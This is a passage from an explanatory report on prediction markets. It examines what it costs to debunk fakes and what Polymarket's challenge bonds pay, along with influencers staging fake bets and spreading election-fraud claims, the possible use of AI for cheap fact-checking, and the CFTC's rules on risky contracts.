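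There is better evidence that traders can correct misleading information when they already know how it misleads. In *Public Information Bias and Prediction Market Accuracy*, Gruca and Berg found that real-money markets on seven local US elections gave significantly more accurate forecasts than pre-election polls. They attribute this to traders earning money by correcting a known bias. Traders who already know which way the polls lean have almost nothing to check, but with a new fake they first have to find out that it is fake.

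### When checking pays

Checking the bridge memo can be profitable. Suppose an engineer spends two hours on the phone with the city to confirm that the memo is forged, and values the time at $100. Sellers are offering 4,000 No contracts at 65 cents. The engineer buys them all for $2,600, with an expected gain of 15 cents each, or $600 in total. After Kalshi's taker fee of $64 and the $100 of time, the expected profit is $436.

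The bridge still has a 20% chance of closing for some other reason, in which case the engineer loses the whole stake. Publishing the proof and selling No at 80 cents avoids most of that risk but adds a second fee of $45, which leaves $391. Either way, the engineer needs a fairly deep market. With fewer than about 750 contracts on offer, holding to payout would not cover the cost of the phone calls.

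The Median poll shows the opposite case. It raised Bass's price on Kalshi from about 63 cents to 65, so a debunker could have bought No at 35 cents when it was worth 37. A typical trade in that market was under $10. Ten dollars buys 28 contracts, which would gain 56 cents on average and cost 45 cents in fees. That leaves a profit of 11 cents for debunking the poll, which took Noah Goldberg of the *Los Angeles Times* about four days.

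A larger bet would hardly have helped. Buying 10,000 No contracts at 35 cents would have earned an expected $200, less $159 in fees. The $3,500 would also have been tied up until the election in November, which would have cost another $31 in interest at 4% a year and left an expected profit of about $10. The debunker would have had a 63% chance of losing more than $3,600. An order that size would probably also have pushed the Yes price back toward 63 cents before the debunker had finished buying.

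A faker already knows the truth, so they can buy No while the price is inflated, then confess and earn the debunker's profit without any checking. But Kalshi found no sign that Rahil Prakash, who made up the Median polls, had bet on the races.

### Why some false prices should survive

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why a market can't correct every error when information costs money. If prices always reflected what checkers had learned, other people could read it from the price for free, and checkers would never recover their costs. They would stop checking, and prices would stop reflecting the facts. Checkers can therefore cover their costs only if some errors remain in prices for them to profit from.

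How large an error can go uncorrected depends on the cost of checking and on how many contracts a checker can buy. The table shows the smallest gap between f and t that is worth correcting on Kalshi when the false price is 65 cents. The calculation includes the fee of 1.6 cents a contract but not the cost of tying up money.

| Cost of checking | 100 contracts available | 1,000 contracts | 10,000 contracts |
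|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 1.8 cents | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| $4 | 5.6 cents | 2 cents | 1.6 cents |
| $100 | no gap is large enough | 11.6 cents | 2.6 cents |

In thin markets, exposing a fake may not earn a trader enough to justify a couple of hours' work, even if the fake has moved the price a lot. In deep markets, the fee determines how small a false move is still worth exposing. A trader can pay a lower fee by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it, but someone else may expose the fake first.

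The economist Christoph Siemroth modeled traders who can pay for information before they invest, and found that those with large sums at stake buy it to protect their investment. In his model, giving every trader more money usually made the market price less biased. Few traders had large sums at stake on the small congressional races where $100 could move the price by 5 cents.

A distant payout date also discourages people from correcting false prices. Suppose a false report raises the price of a long shot from 5 cents to 10 on a contract that pays out in two years. Someone who knows the report is false can buy No for 90 cents when it is worth 95, for an expected gain of 5 cents. But 90 cents invested elsewhere at 4% a year would earn more than 7 cents by then. Unless the exchange pays interest on the bet, that person does better by leaving the false price alone.

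### When the false record decides the bet

These calculations assume that the oracle will eventually rule according to the facts. If somebody falsifies the record that settles a contract, a person who knows the truth and bets on it can lose the whole stake.

Let π again be the chance that the false outcome is ruled true. A bet on the truth then gains f − π per contract instead of f − t. Suppose someone noticed the false Russian advance on the map of Myrnohrad before Polymarket paid out, and the edit had pushed the price of Yes to 90 cents. If they thought there was a 97% chance that Polymarket would follow the map, No cost 10 cents and was worth 3, so the profitable bet was Yes, which cost 90 cents and was worth 97. They would also have had a reason to keep quiet until the payout, since an early correction by the Institute for the Study of War could have made Yes worthless.

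The market rewards people for predicting the ruling, so someone who spots a false record can profit by betting on the outcome it supports, even if they had no part in falsifying it. Honest traders can also do this without knowing the record is false, as someone watching the Paris airport's temperature feed might have done.

Pushing the price that settles a contract has a similar effect. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator's losses go to the people who do research. In the model by Dai and colleagues, an ordinary bettor's losses go to the manipulator, the contract's market maker and the dealers who sell the manipulator the asset, none of whom has checked anything.

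### Who exposed the known fakes

Published accounts of the main cases credit people whose pay did not come from a winning bet.

| Case | Who exposed it | What paid for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Median Strategies polls | a *Los Angeles Times* reporter; *The Guardian* then identified the author | newspaper salaries |
| Myrnohrad map | bettors complained, 404 Media reported the link to the bet, and the institute admitted the edit | a news outlet's budget; the institute's need to protect its reputation |
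| Paris thermometer | traders, analysts and meteorologists raised the alarm; Météo-France inspected the station | mostly the weather service's own budget |
| Forged reply from Emanuel Fabian | Fabian | a newspaper salary |
| False report of a US–Iran deal in Polymarket's news timeline | researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center | a research budget |

This list probably understates what traders do. People who recognize a fake and quietly bet against it don't make the news, and their bets may be part of the reason some prices never moved. But quiet bets also give the public and the exchange no proof of the fake.

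Traders played their largest role in the Paris case. According to Michigan Public, analysts and other traders scrutinized the bettor who won $21,398. Complaints like theirs take little effort because Polymarket's trades are public. But only Météo-France's technicians could inspect the station, which was behind the airport fence.

Losing bettors have a financial reason to complain, but that motive also makes them less credible. Meduza reports that a Polymarket user who publicly accused the institute of falsifying its maps in late 2025 drew more criticism than support on social media. A complaint also pays only if the exchange reverses the ruling, and Polymarket had already paid the holders of Yes on Myrnohrad when the institute admitted the edit.

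### What a successful challenger earns

The clearest payment for exposing a false claim is on Polymarket's offshore exchange, where a proposer and a challenger each post a bond, typically $750. The loser forfeits the bond, and the winner gets part of it.

A successful challenger on Polymarket earns $250. A version of Polymarket's rules from May 2026 gives the winner half of the loser's $750 bond, which would be $375, but UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* explains that the oracle first deducts a "final fee" and splits only what is left. According to UMA's *Approved Collateral Types*, the fee is $250 for a bond in USDC, a digital dollar, so the challenger earns (750 − 250) / 2 = $250. UMA keeps the rest of the bond. If the challenger received all of it, a liar who was about to be caught could challenge the lie from a second account and lose nothing.

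The challenger gains $250 if right and loses $750 if wrong, so challenging is profitable on average only if more than 75% of challenges succeed. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process* says that most disputes go the challenger's way and that challenging is a better bet than proposing. This looks optimistic given the figures in UMA's *UMIP-188*, a 2025 proposal to change the fee. In May 2025, people challenged 1.8% of requests to the oracle, winning in 1.0% and losing in 0.8%, a success rate of 56%. At that rate, the average challenger lost nearly $200.

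Careful challengers surely do better than average, and some of the others may not care about the bond, since UMA says that some traders make proposals or challenges to move the odds. A challenger who also holds contracts can gain more than the reward. Someone with 1,000 No shares that will become worthless if a false Yes stands gains $1,250 by winning, so challenging is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above 37.5%. Most of the incentive to correct a large market therefore comes from the bets of people who would lose if the false result stood, and it exists only if they are watching during the two-hour window.

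The reward depends little on the harm a false ruling would cause. One commenter on the 2025 proposal complained that a sports market with $2 million in volume might need a bond of only $350, while a market on what somebody will say with $100 in volume might need $750. After the final fee, the reward would be $50 for correcting the first and $250 for the second. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) describes a newer version of the oracle that lets its managers set the bond for each request, so they could now tie the reward to the money at stake.

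*UMIP-188* proposed doubling the final fee to $500 to discourage careless proposals and challenges, but the fee remains $250. Higher bonds can raise the reward for a correct challenge, as a defender of the plan argued, but only through the part of the bond that the two sides split. The fee goes to UMA. If the fee had doubled and the rest of the bond had stayed at $500, a challenger would have risked $1,000 to earn the same $250, and the chance of winning needed to break even would have risen to 80%.

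Most of the money goes to people who challenge proposals made too early. Of the successful challenges in May 2025, nine in ten were to early proposals and one in ten were to wrong answers. Proposing early can be a real error, since a review after a game may change the winner, but challengers also collect when the proposed answer is right. In July 2025, a trader proposed outcomes for all 40 drivers in a NASCAR race one minute after the finish, and other users challenged every one because the trader had not waited for the inspection. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* says the proposals were accurate. If the challengers won all 40 disputes, they would have collected $10,000, about as much as the whole market was worth.

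A reward for catching errors can also encourage people to cause them. The commenter who complained about the size of the bonds also accused people in Polymarket's chat channels and comment sections of baiting newcomers into proposing outcomes too soon. Anyone who did this could then challenge the proposal and take $250 of the newcomer's bond.

The forfeited bonds also don't cover the full cost of a ruling. UMA receives $500 from the losing side of a $750 dispute, but in 2025 it spent an average of $584 per vote just to reimburse voters for blockchain fees. It also pays voters in newly issued tokens, so its token holders subsidize the checking.

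### Short sellers, whistleblowers and replication markets

Short sellers in the stock market do what a debunker would do on Kalshi, but with more money available. They borrow shares and sell them, publish evidence that the company is overvalued, and profit by buying the shares back if the price falls. In June 2011, the research firm Muddy Waters bet against Sino-Forest, a Chinese timber company listed in Toronto, and accused it of fraud. The shares lost most of their value within weeks. Ontario's securities regulator concluded in 2017 that the company had defrauded investors.

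*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian, 2016) found that short sellers with little money of their own could profit by correcting the prices of overvalued shares. These short sellers spent heavily on research, then published it so that existing shareholders would sell. The same method could work on an event contract, but the gains are usually smaller. The shares of a fraudulent company can lose nearly all their value, whereas exposing the Median poll could only return the price of Bass's contract to about 63 cents.

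Paying people to expose fakes also gives them a reason to invent exposés. Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies in *Short and Distort* (2020). Share prices tended to fall after an attack and then recover, which suggests that many of the attacks were misleading. The forged reply in which Fabian seemed to admit an error about the Beit Shemesh missile was likewise a false correction.

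Whistleblower awards pay people directly for evidence, without requiring a bet. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. A likely reason is that US law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, and much of health care depends on government payments.

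The CFTC, which regulates Kalshi, can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only in cases with sanctions above $1 million. George Santos agreed to pay about $35,000 and the former teleprompter operator Gabriel Perez about $172,500, so neither case would have qualified. Without the threshold, the maximum awards would have been about $10,500 and $52,000, far more than a challenger earns from a bond. The awards are better suited to frauds that a colleague or friend knows about, such as the bribing of a clerk, than to frauds by a stranger with a new crypto wallet.

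Scientists have used prediction markets to forecast which published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on psychology studies that other teams were repeating. Market prices correctly predicted the results of 29 of the 41 completed replications (71%), while a survey of the same traders was right 58% of the time. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects and found that the markets were right about 73% of 103 findings.

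These results show that traders can identify doubtful claims, but the traders did not pay for the proof. The organizers gave them money to bet with, and separate teams repeated the experiments. Without those teams, no contract could have paid out. A market on whether Median had really interviewed 560 voters would also have needed a sponsor to make the betting worthwhile and somebody to demand the interview records.

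### What AI does to the cost of checking

AI tools have made simple checks much cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that one check takes $1 to $4 of a person's time. They cite recent tests in which AI agents searched the web to answer questions, at a cost of between a few cents and about 20 cents per question.

The saving matters because a checker also has to pay for the checks that find nothing. In May 2025, about 10 of every 1,000 proposed outcomes were successfully challenged, so catching all 10 would have earned $2,500 at $250 each. Checking all 1,000 would cost $4,000 at $4 each. An AI search at 20 cents each would cut that to $200, making the work profitable if the agent made no mistakes and nobody else challenged first.

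Mistakes are the harder problem. In the test on Kalshi questions described earlier, when three models agreed with high confidence, their answer contradicted the official ruling about 2% of the time. At that rate, a checker would wrongly flag about 20 of the 990 sound proposals, along with the 10 bad ones. Challenging all 30 would earn $2,500 and lose $15,000. Having a person spend 20 minutes reviewing each of the 30 flagged proposals would add only $120 in costs, so a cheap AI search followed by human review could pay well. The profit per check has probably fallen since then, because challenges have become rarer and only the first person to make a correct challenge gets paid.

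Cheaper checks help less with small price errors. In the table above, cutting the cost of a check from $4 to 20 cents lowers the smallest gap worth correcting from 5.6 cents to 1.8 cents when only 100 contracts are available. When 10,000 are available, it makes almost no difference, because fees make up nearly all of the trader's cost.

An AI agent can also check only the evidence it can reach. It could compare the Paris airport's temperature with readings from nearby stations, but it couldn't inspect the instrument. It could probably have found the domain registration and GitHub profile that led *The Guardian* to Prakash, but those records only identified the person behind the website. The admission that the polls were fake came after a reporter kept asking Median questions.

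## Do platforms and their paid promoters spread false claims?

An exchange earns fees when people trade, whoever wins the bets. At Polymarket's rate for elections, a trader who accepts an offer on a 50-cent contract pays a fee of 1.25 cents. The exchange therefore recovers a $500 payment to a promoter once followers have bought 40,000 such contracts for $20,000, whether or not the post was true. The promoter doesn't need to hold any contracts either, and earns B − C − dF, where B is now the payment for the post.

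### Staged wins

Polymarket paid creators to film themselves placing fake bets. In *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Long, Ostroff and colleagues (2026) examined ten TikTok creators whose videos Polymarket's marketing contractor had singled out for promotion. The ten posted 1,105 videos promoting Polymarket between December 2025 and mid-May 2026. In 778 of them, the creators appeared to place bets totaling about $1.9 million, none of which were real.

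Polymarket had built near-perfect copies of its website for the filming. One had the address "poiymarket.com", which looks like the real one when the "i" is a capital. The reporters found more than a dozen differences between the copies and the real site. In one video, the buttons were labeled "YES" and "NIR", short for Northern Ireland, where the real site would have used "YES" and "NO".

In January a college student, George Makihara, appeared to win $100,000 by betting that President Trump would say "McDonald's" in public that month. But Trump said the word in a clip that was two months old. The reporters also checked Polymarket's public trading records and found that more than 50 real accounts made that bet in January, and all lost.

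In 128 videos, creators used old clips, altered articles or other misleading material to show how a bet had turned out. Of these, 118 (92%) showed wins, worth almost $900,000 in all. At least 69 of those 118 bets would have lost if actually placed, and together the 118 would have lost more than $166,000 overall.

Creators told the reporters that they often made $2,000 to $3,000 a month and that Polymarket had instructed them not to disclose the payments. They sent finished videos to the company, which asked them to reshoot any that were dull or obviously fake. These accounts suggest that Polymarket shares responsibility for the deception.

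A marketing firm called Virality then paid other people, often teenagers in Asia, to repost the footage. It paid only those with at least 60% of their audience in the United States, where Polymarket had agreed in 2022 to stop offering its crypto exchange. The reposts drew more than 140 million views. Polymarket also paid to promote at least 19 videos that discussed trading on inside information or other ways to manipulate a market. In one, the streamer Adin Ross said he could easily use inside knowledge to bet on the release date of an album by Drake, an acquaintance. Polymarket's rules prohibit trading on confidential information.

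Polymarket told the *Journal* that it was "committed to maintaining accurate, fair, and transparent markets" and would audit its promotional content. In the statement as quoted, it did not dispute that the bets were fake. The "poiymarket" site went offline after the reporters asked about it. Razeen Khan, a former creator, compared the videos to fast-food commercials, in which the burger looks better than the one you get. But the videos did more than exaggerate, since most of the bets shown as wins would have lost.

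The ten creators are not a random sample, since the contractor had picked them as the ones to boost. The investigation also did not cover Kalshi. In August the New York City Council began investigating the marketing of Kalshi, Polymarket, Coinbase and Gemini Titan, according to CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* (2026).

### The Los Angeles vote count

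Paid influencers used real odds to support false claims of fraud in the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026. The top two candidates would advance to a November runoff. Before the vote, the odds on both exchanges favored Spencer Pratt to finish second, although the largest polls had him third, according to an NPR story published by LAist. Pratt was second on election night, but Nithya Raman overtook him on June 7 as officials counted more ballots, and the Associated Press called second place for her the next day.

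As Pratt's odds fell, Mila Joy, an influencer with half a million followers on X, reshared a Polymarket graph of the decline and wrote that officials were "counting votes until SPENCER LOSES". David Freeman, who posts as Gunther Eagleman to 1.7 million followers, shared Kalshi's odds and asked whether California was cheating to get Pratt out. Both posts carried a small "paid partnership" label. Two former employees told NPR that the companies offered as much as $500 a post.

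The odds moved because of how California normally counts votes. The state accepts ballots that arrive up to a week after election day if they were postmarked in time, and officials have to verify mailed and dropped-off ballots before counting them. Ballots counted late usually favor Democrats, who vote by mail more often. Market prices estimate who will be ahead when the count is finished, so they can turn against a candidate who is still leading. *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on June 6 Pratt had 28.2% of the counted votes and Raman had 24.9%, while Polymarket's odds of advancing were 6% for Pratt and 95% for Raman.

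After Raman won a batch of ballots by 21 points, an election analyst quoted by Pearl estimated that Raman needed to win the remaining ballots by 9 or 10 points. If that estimate and the 3.3-point gap describe the same point in the count, about a quarter of the ballots were still uncounted. If she had also won those by 21 points, she would have finished about 3 points ahead.

Suppose traders expected that, with a standard deviation of 7 points. She would have a 95% chance of beating Pratt by at least 9.5 points among the remaining ballots, which is what Polymarket showed. A day earlier, the analyst had thought she needed 12 or 13 points. If traders expected a margin of 15 at that point, with a standard deviation of 10, her chance was 60%. One batch of ballots could therefore have moved the price by 35 cents without anybody tampering with a vote.

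A graph of the odds looks more suspicious than a graph of the votes. Stephen Richer, a Republican who used to run elections in Maricopa County, Arizona, told NPR that people who denied the 2020 result had used graphs in which Joe Biden's total suddenly jumped, and he described prediction market graphs as "a similar story".

Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, thinks influencers have a financial motive to allege fraud. They attract attention by sharing odds their audience likes, and if the odds turn out wrong, alleging fraud puts their contract at less risk than admitting that the exchange's odds misled people. That is plausible, but people made fraud claims about late ballots before these contracts existed. Trump also called the race "rigged" without evidence, and as far as anyone knows, neither company was paying him for posts. The payments probably did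 more to spread the claims, and to give them a graph, than to create them.

### What the companies did about the posts

Kalshi told the influencers to delete the posts, and some did, including Freeman. By June 8 it had banned its paid promoters from questioning an election's integrity or undermining an official election ruling. A former employee said the company had previously taken a mostly hands-off approach.

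Polymarket told creators about its content guidelines but did not ask anyone to delete a post. Two posts about Raman's rising odds lost their "paid partnership" labels, and the Miami Herald reported that Polymarket had directed influencers to remove the labels. Removing a label leaves the claim online but hides the company's paid connection to it from readers. Polymarket had no rule specifically about election falsehoods, though it said denying an election result would break its general rule against misleading information.

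The Block's *Polymarket paid creators to stage fake winning bets on dummy sites* (2026) cites a Politico report that Polymarket's chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber, used a personal PayPal account to pay people who promoted its odds on X without marking the posts as advertisements. Modabber sent creators and influencers at least $350,000.

In October, Kalshi sent its partners a memo with stricter terms for the midterms. Partners may not question the "integrity or accuracy" of any official vote tally, and Kalshi will end its partnership with anyone who posts, without evidence, that a result was rigged or corrupted (The Straits Times, *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation*, 2026).

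The first rule has no exception for evidence, so a partner who reported a real counting error would break it. Both rules cover only official results, so a partner who reshared Karen Bass's rising odds after the false Median polls would not have broken either one. Partners are also still paid for attracting attention, although losing a contract worth up to $500 a post is a real penalty for someone who posts often.

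### Odds as a complement to polls

Elisabeth Diana, Kalshi's head of communications, told AFP that Kalshi should be seen as "a complement to traditional polling". She said people trade on what they think will happen, while in polls they say what they want to happen. Kalshi adds that a probability is not a guarantee. This is a fair description of what the odds measure, but it is easy to confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. If a candidate leads by 4 points in the polls, and the polls' error on the lead has a standard deviation of 6 points, the candidate has about a 75% chance of winning. Someone who reads 75% as a share of the vote will expect a landslide and may distrust a 52–48 result.

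Market odds and polls also draw on different people. The elections journalist Nathaniel Rakich told Columbia Journalism Review that odds reflect the conventional wisdom of "the type of people who put bets on elections". The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* counted 39,820 Polymarket wallets that had bet on this year's congressional races. Only ten markets had reached 1,000 participants, roughly the number in most political polls.

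Unrepresentative bettors can still be right. In a model from *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), each voter's choice depends on a personal leaning, v, and on the state of the race, e, which affects some voters more than others. A candidate's expected share of the vote, S(e), rises with e, so with many voters the candidate almost certainly wins if e is above the point e* where

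S(e*) = 1/2

Traders who would never vote like the average person can therefore predict the winner if they can tell which side of e* the race is on. They will get it wrong if they assume the country feels the same way as people like themselves.

Prediction markets' accuracy in the 2024 campaign varied by platform. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) describes a study by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the campaign, and urges newsrooms to be cautious. The Intercept (2025), apparently citing the same study, reports that markets beat chance 78% of the time on Kalshi, 67% on Polymarket and 93% on PredictIt. PredictIt did best despite having the strictest limits on bets, so more money did not mean better forecasts, although the sites may not have listed the same questions.

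### Odds in the news

News partnerships bring the odds to people who would never visit an exchange. Polymarket has a deal with Dow Jones, and Kalshi agreed in late 2025 to supply its odds to CNN and then CNBC. A partnership doesn't always discourage critical reporting, since the *Journal*, which Dow Jones publishes, exposed Polymarket's staged videos.

The greater risk is that a price move becomes a news story by itself. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* imagines CNN covering an unexplained jump in JD Vance's price around the clock in October 2028, while Democrats insist that somebody has rigged the market. Causing such a jump would not be technically difficult in a thin market. Showing viewers how much money it would take to move the price by 5 cents would help them judge it.

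*Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that odds also matter because everyone knows that others have seen them. Donors, reporters and party officials can treat the odds as a sign of what the others will do. Its example is the market odds that Joe Biden would leave the 2024 race, which rose from about 19% before the June debate to roughly 50% the next day. But the debate alarmed Democrats whether or not they had seen the odds, and the paper does not claim that the market caused the panic.

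### What researchers have measured

In a survey by the Partnership for Large Election Jurisdictions, a network of election officials, over a third of likely voters said they would trust an election less if its result did not match the odds, according to Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026). This is the closest thing to a measurement of voters' reactions, but it covers only what people say they would feel, and they might say the same about a result that differed from the polls. If they are sincere, even accurate odds could reduce trust, because about 20 favorites should lose among 200 races in which the favorite is priced at 90%.

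Jared DeMarinis, Maryland's elections chief, worries that lopsided odds will keep voters at home, and has banned poll workers from betting on elections. No known study has tested whether odds affect turnout. Researchers would have to show the odds to a random group of voters and compare that group's turnout with everyone else's. The 140 million views of the Polymarket clips show how many times the clips played, not how many people believed them.

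The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, which monitors election rumors, began tracking this year how people misrepresent prediction markets online. Before the midterms, Rachel Moran, a senior research scientist there, told AFP that money gives people "more reason to create these rumors" and that the subject was becoming a significant part of the Center's work. She did not say how many such rumors the Center had found or how far they had spread, and the Center has no known findings on the November vote itself. In June, NPR quoted Richer as expecting election denial to be severe in November.

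The day after the midterms, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote on X that "the elites" live in a bubble and that ordinary people trading on the exchange had seen what the experts missed. Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, replied, "Give me a break." Other forecasters quoted in *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab* (LoGiurato, 2026) said Kalshi was taking credit for a record that largely belonged to others. Traders can read the public forecasts before they bet, so an accurate price may partly reflect those forecasts. To support Mansour's claim, Kalshi would have to find the races in which its prices and the forecasts favored different candidates, and count how often each was right.

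## What does the law forbid, and who enforces it?

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on prediction markets, restricts what an exchange may list and punishes people who use lies or manipulation to move a price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the law, but the CFTC's rules for exchanges do not bind Polymarket's offshore exchange, which hosted the bets behind the Myrnohrad map, the Paris thermometer and the threats to Emanuel Fabian.

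### What an exchange may list

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It must also enforce the terms of its contracts and monitor trading to prevent manipulation, distorted prices and disruption of settlement, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (March 2026), a request for public comment. A contract that pays out based on one unguarded thermometer is hard to reconcile with these duties, but the Act doesn't specify how many readings are enough or who must protect the instrument.

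The exchange is the first to judge whether a contract complies with the law, and it certifies this to the CFTC in writing. Trading can start one business day after the agency receives the certificate. Exchanges listed an average of about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020. In 2025 they certified about 1,600, or more than six every working day, so the CFTC has little time to study a contract before people bet on it.

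A separate provision, the "Special Rule", lets the CFTC ban contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activities that the agency adds by regulation, if it finds the contracts contrary to the public interest. The CFTC implemented the provision in 2011 through Rule 40.11. According to the law firm Cahill, that version banned the five named categories without defining them or requiring the statute's public-interest finding, and nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

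The Special Rule's list does not include elections, the weather or the words in a speech, so the rule offers no obvious way to stop a contract on Karen Bass's reelection, the high temperature in Paris or what the president will say. The rule also seems to exempt contracts on commodity prices, such as the five-minute Bitcoin contracts, although the exemption cites a section of the Act that does not exist. The CFTC believes this is a drafting error. For all of these contracts, the main protection is the exchange's duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate.

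### The bans on fraud and manipulation

The Act's bans on fraud apply to everyone. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbids knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading statement of an important fact in connection with a swap, the type of derivative that the agency considers most event contracts to be. Another provision bans manipulating a price or trying to. An older one, written with grain traders in mind, bans knowingly false reports on "crop or market information or conditions" that tend to affect prices.

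None of these bans requires the offender to make a profit, so they could cover partisans who bid up a candidate's odds at a loss. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) mentions trading designed to create "apparent momentum" around a narrative. Proving intent would be the hard part, because a partisan who buys too much of a favorite candidate may just be optimistic.

Manipulating a price is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. In a civil case, the CFTC can seek a penalty of $1 million (adjusted for inflation) or three times the gain, whichever is larger. For a profit the size of George Santos's, a $1 million penalty would deter anyone who thought the chance of getting caught was above about 2%, whereas the penalty he paid would deter only people who thought it was above 50%.

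### From the March advisory to the retail proposal

On January 29, 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig told staff to withdraw a 2024 proposal that would have restricted contracts on politics and sports, according to the law firm K&L Gates. In February, the agency's enforcement staff issued an advisory after an exchange closed two cases involving inside information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

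In March CFTC staff warned exchanges that contracts decided by one person or a small group carry a greater risk of manipulation. A request for comment followed within days and included questions on inside information. It defined a prediction market as a registered exchange that offers event contracts, which excluded the offshore Polymarket.

On June 10 the CFTC proposed replacing Rule 40.11's blanket ban with a review of individual contracts (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* gives two of the proposal's examples. A bet on an attack that kills more than ten civilians in Baghdad would involve terrorism, but a bet on whether airports will adopt better screening would not, even though terrorism is the reason for the screening.

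In its proposal, the agency was concerned that a few people could cause the outcome of some sports bets. A bet on a particular athlete's injury gives people a reason to hurt the athlete. The Washington Examiner's *War, high school football, and refs* quotes the agency as saying that bets on officiating depend on "a small number of discrete human decisions". The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations* reports the same concern about bets on a single baseball pitch, hockey shot or basketball foul. The agency called war, terrorism and assassination markets a possible national security risk.

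In September the CFTC warned that bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry a higher risk of manipulation, which exchanges must address before listing them, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. This warning fits the cases of Santos, the teleprompter operator and the Coinbase earnings call better than anything in the June proposal, because the Special Rule doesn't cover speeches and guest lists.

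On November 23 the CFTC adopted a rule on trade data for "fully collateralized" event contracts, in which each side pays its maximum loss up front. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, writes that the rule ends nine years of temporary exemptions. From January 29, 2027, exchanges will report these trades under the system used for futures, and they will have to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

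Identity data could help show that one person is behind several accounts. Spotting this is a problem when 1.55 million customer accounts traded sports contracts in one month, December 2025, a figure Gayed takes from the December 4 rule. The data won't help much when a bettor uses a friend's account. The rule also would not have covered the accounts that bought on the offshore Polymarket after the false Los Angeles poll.

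The CFTC published another proposal on December 3. According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the 226-page proposal would restrict advertising, undisclosed influencer promotions, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds and credit card deposits. A ban on undisclosed promotions would address creators who hide their payments, as Polymarket's creators said they had to do. But the two influencers who suggested fraud in the Los Angeles vote count had labeled their posts as paid partnerships, so a disclosure rule would have left both posts up. The proposal has no force until the CFTC adopts it.

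### What the final rule says about risky contracts

On December 4 the CFTC adopted the new Rule 40.11 and an appendix on how it will judge contracts. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register*, so in early February 2027 at the earliest.

According to Gayed, a contract now "involves" war or another listed activity only if an event in that activity decides the payout. A contract that pays if the United States strikes Iran by March 31 involves war, but one that pays if oil reaches $100 a barrel in March does not, even if a strike is the most likely reason for the price to rise.

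The final rule does not automatically ban war contracts. To ban one, the CFTC has to find that it is contrary to the public interest, after weighing benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The national security concern in the June proposal suggests that a bet on a military strike would probably fail that test. The ban once applied to the whole category, but it would now depend on the agency's judgment, which a later chairman could exercise differently.

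The sports provisions are firmer. *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026) reports how William Havemann, a lawyer for Kalshi, described them in a letter to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. On Havemann's reading, contracts will be contrary to the public interest if they involve player injuries, officiating outcomes, separate actions by specific participants, physical altercations or sports below college level. Kalshi would like the rule to look permissive, so its lawyer has no reason to exaggerate what it bans.

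Bets on a whole game or season will usually pass. Havemann quotes the rule as favoring contracts with "objective and verifiable settlement criteria" on exchanges that watch trading, bar certain people from betting and coordinate with sports bodies. This is the rule's clearest statement on the integrity of settlement, and it concerns sports. The same test would be too weak for weather contracts, because the published reading at Charles de Gaulle Airport was objective and verifiable even though someone had very probably tampered with the instrument.

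The CFTC weighs information held by one person as a risk only in contracts on the listed activities. The September warning and the exchange's own rules apply instead to an aide who knows the wording of a speech or a guest who knows whether they will attend. People who trade on information they had a duty to keep confidential can also be punished under Rule 180.1.

CoinLab reports that a CFTC review must begin within ten days of a contract's listing and may last up to 90 days. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that, under the June proposal, exchanges could still list a contract before the agency ruled against it. A contract on one evening's speech or one day's weather could therefore open and pay out long before the CFTC reached a decision, although a ban would discourage the exchange from listing similar ones.

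### Critics, platforms and Congress

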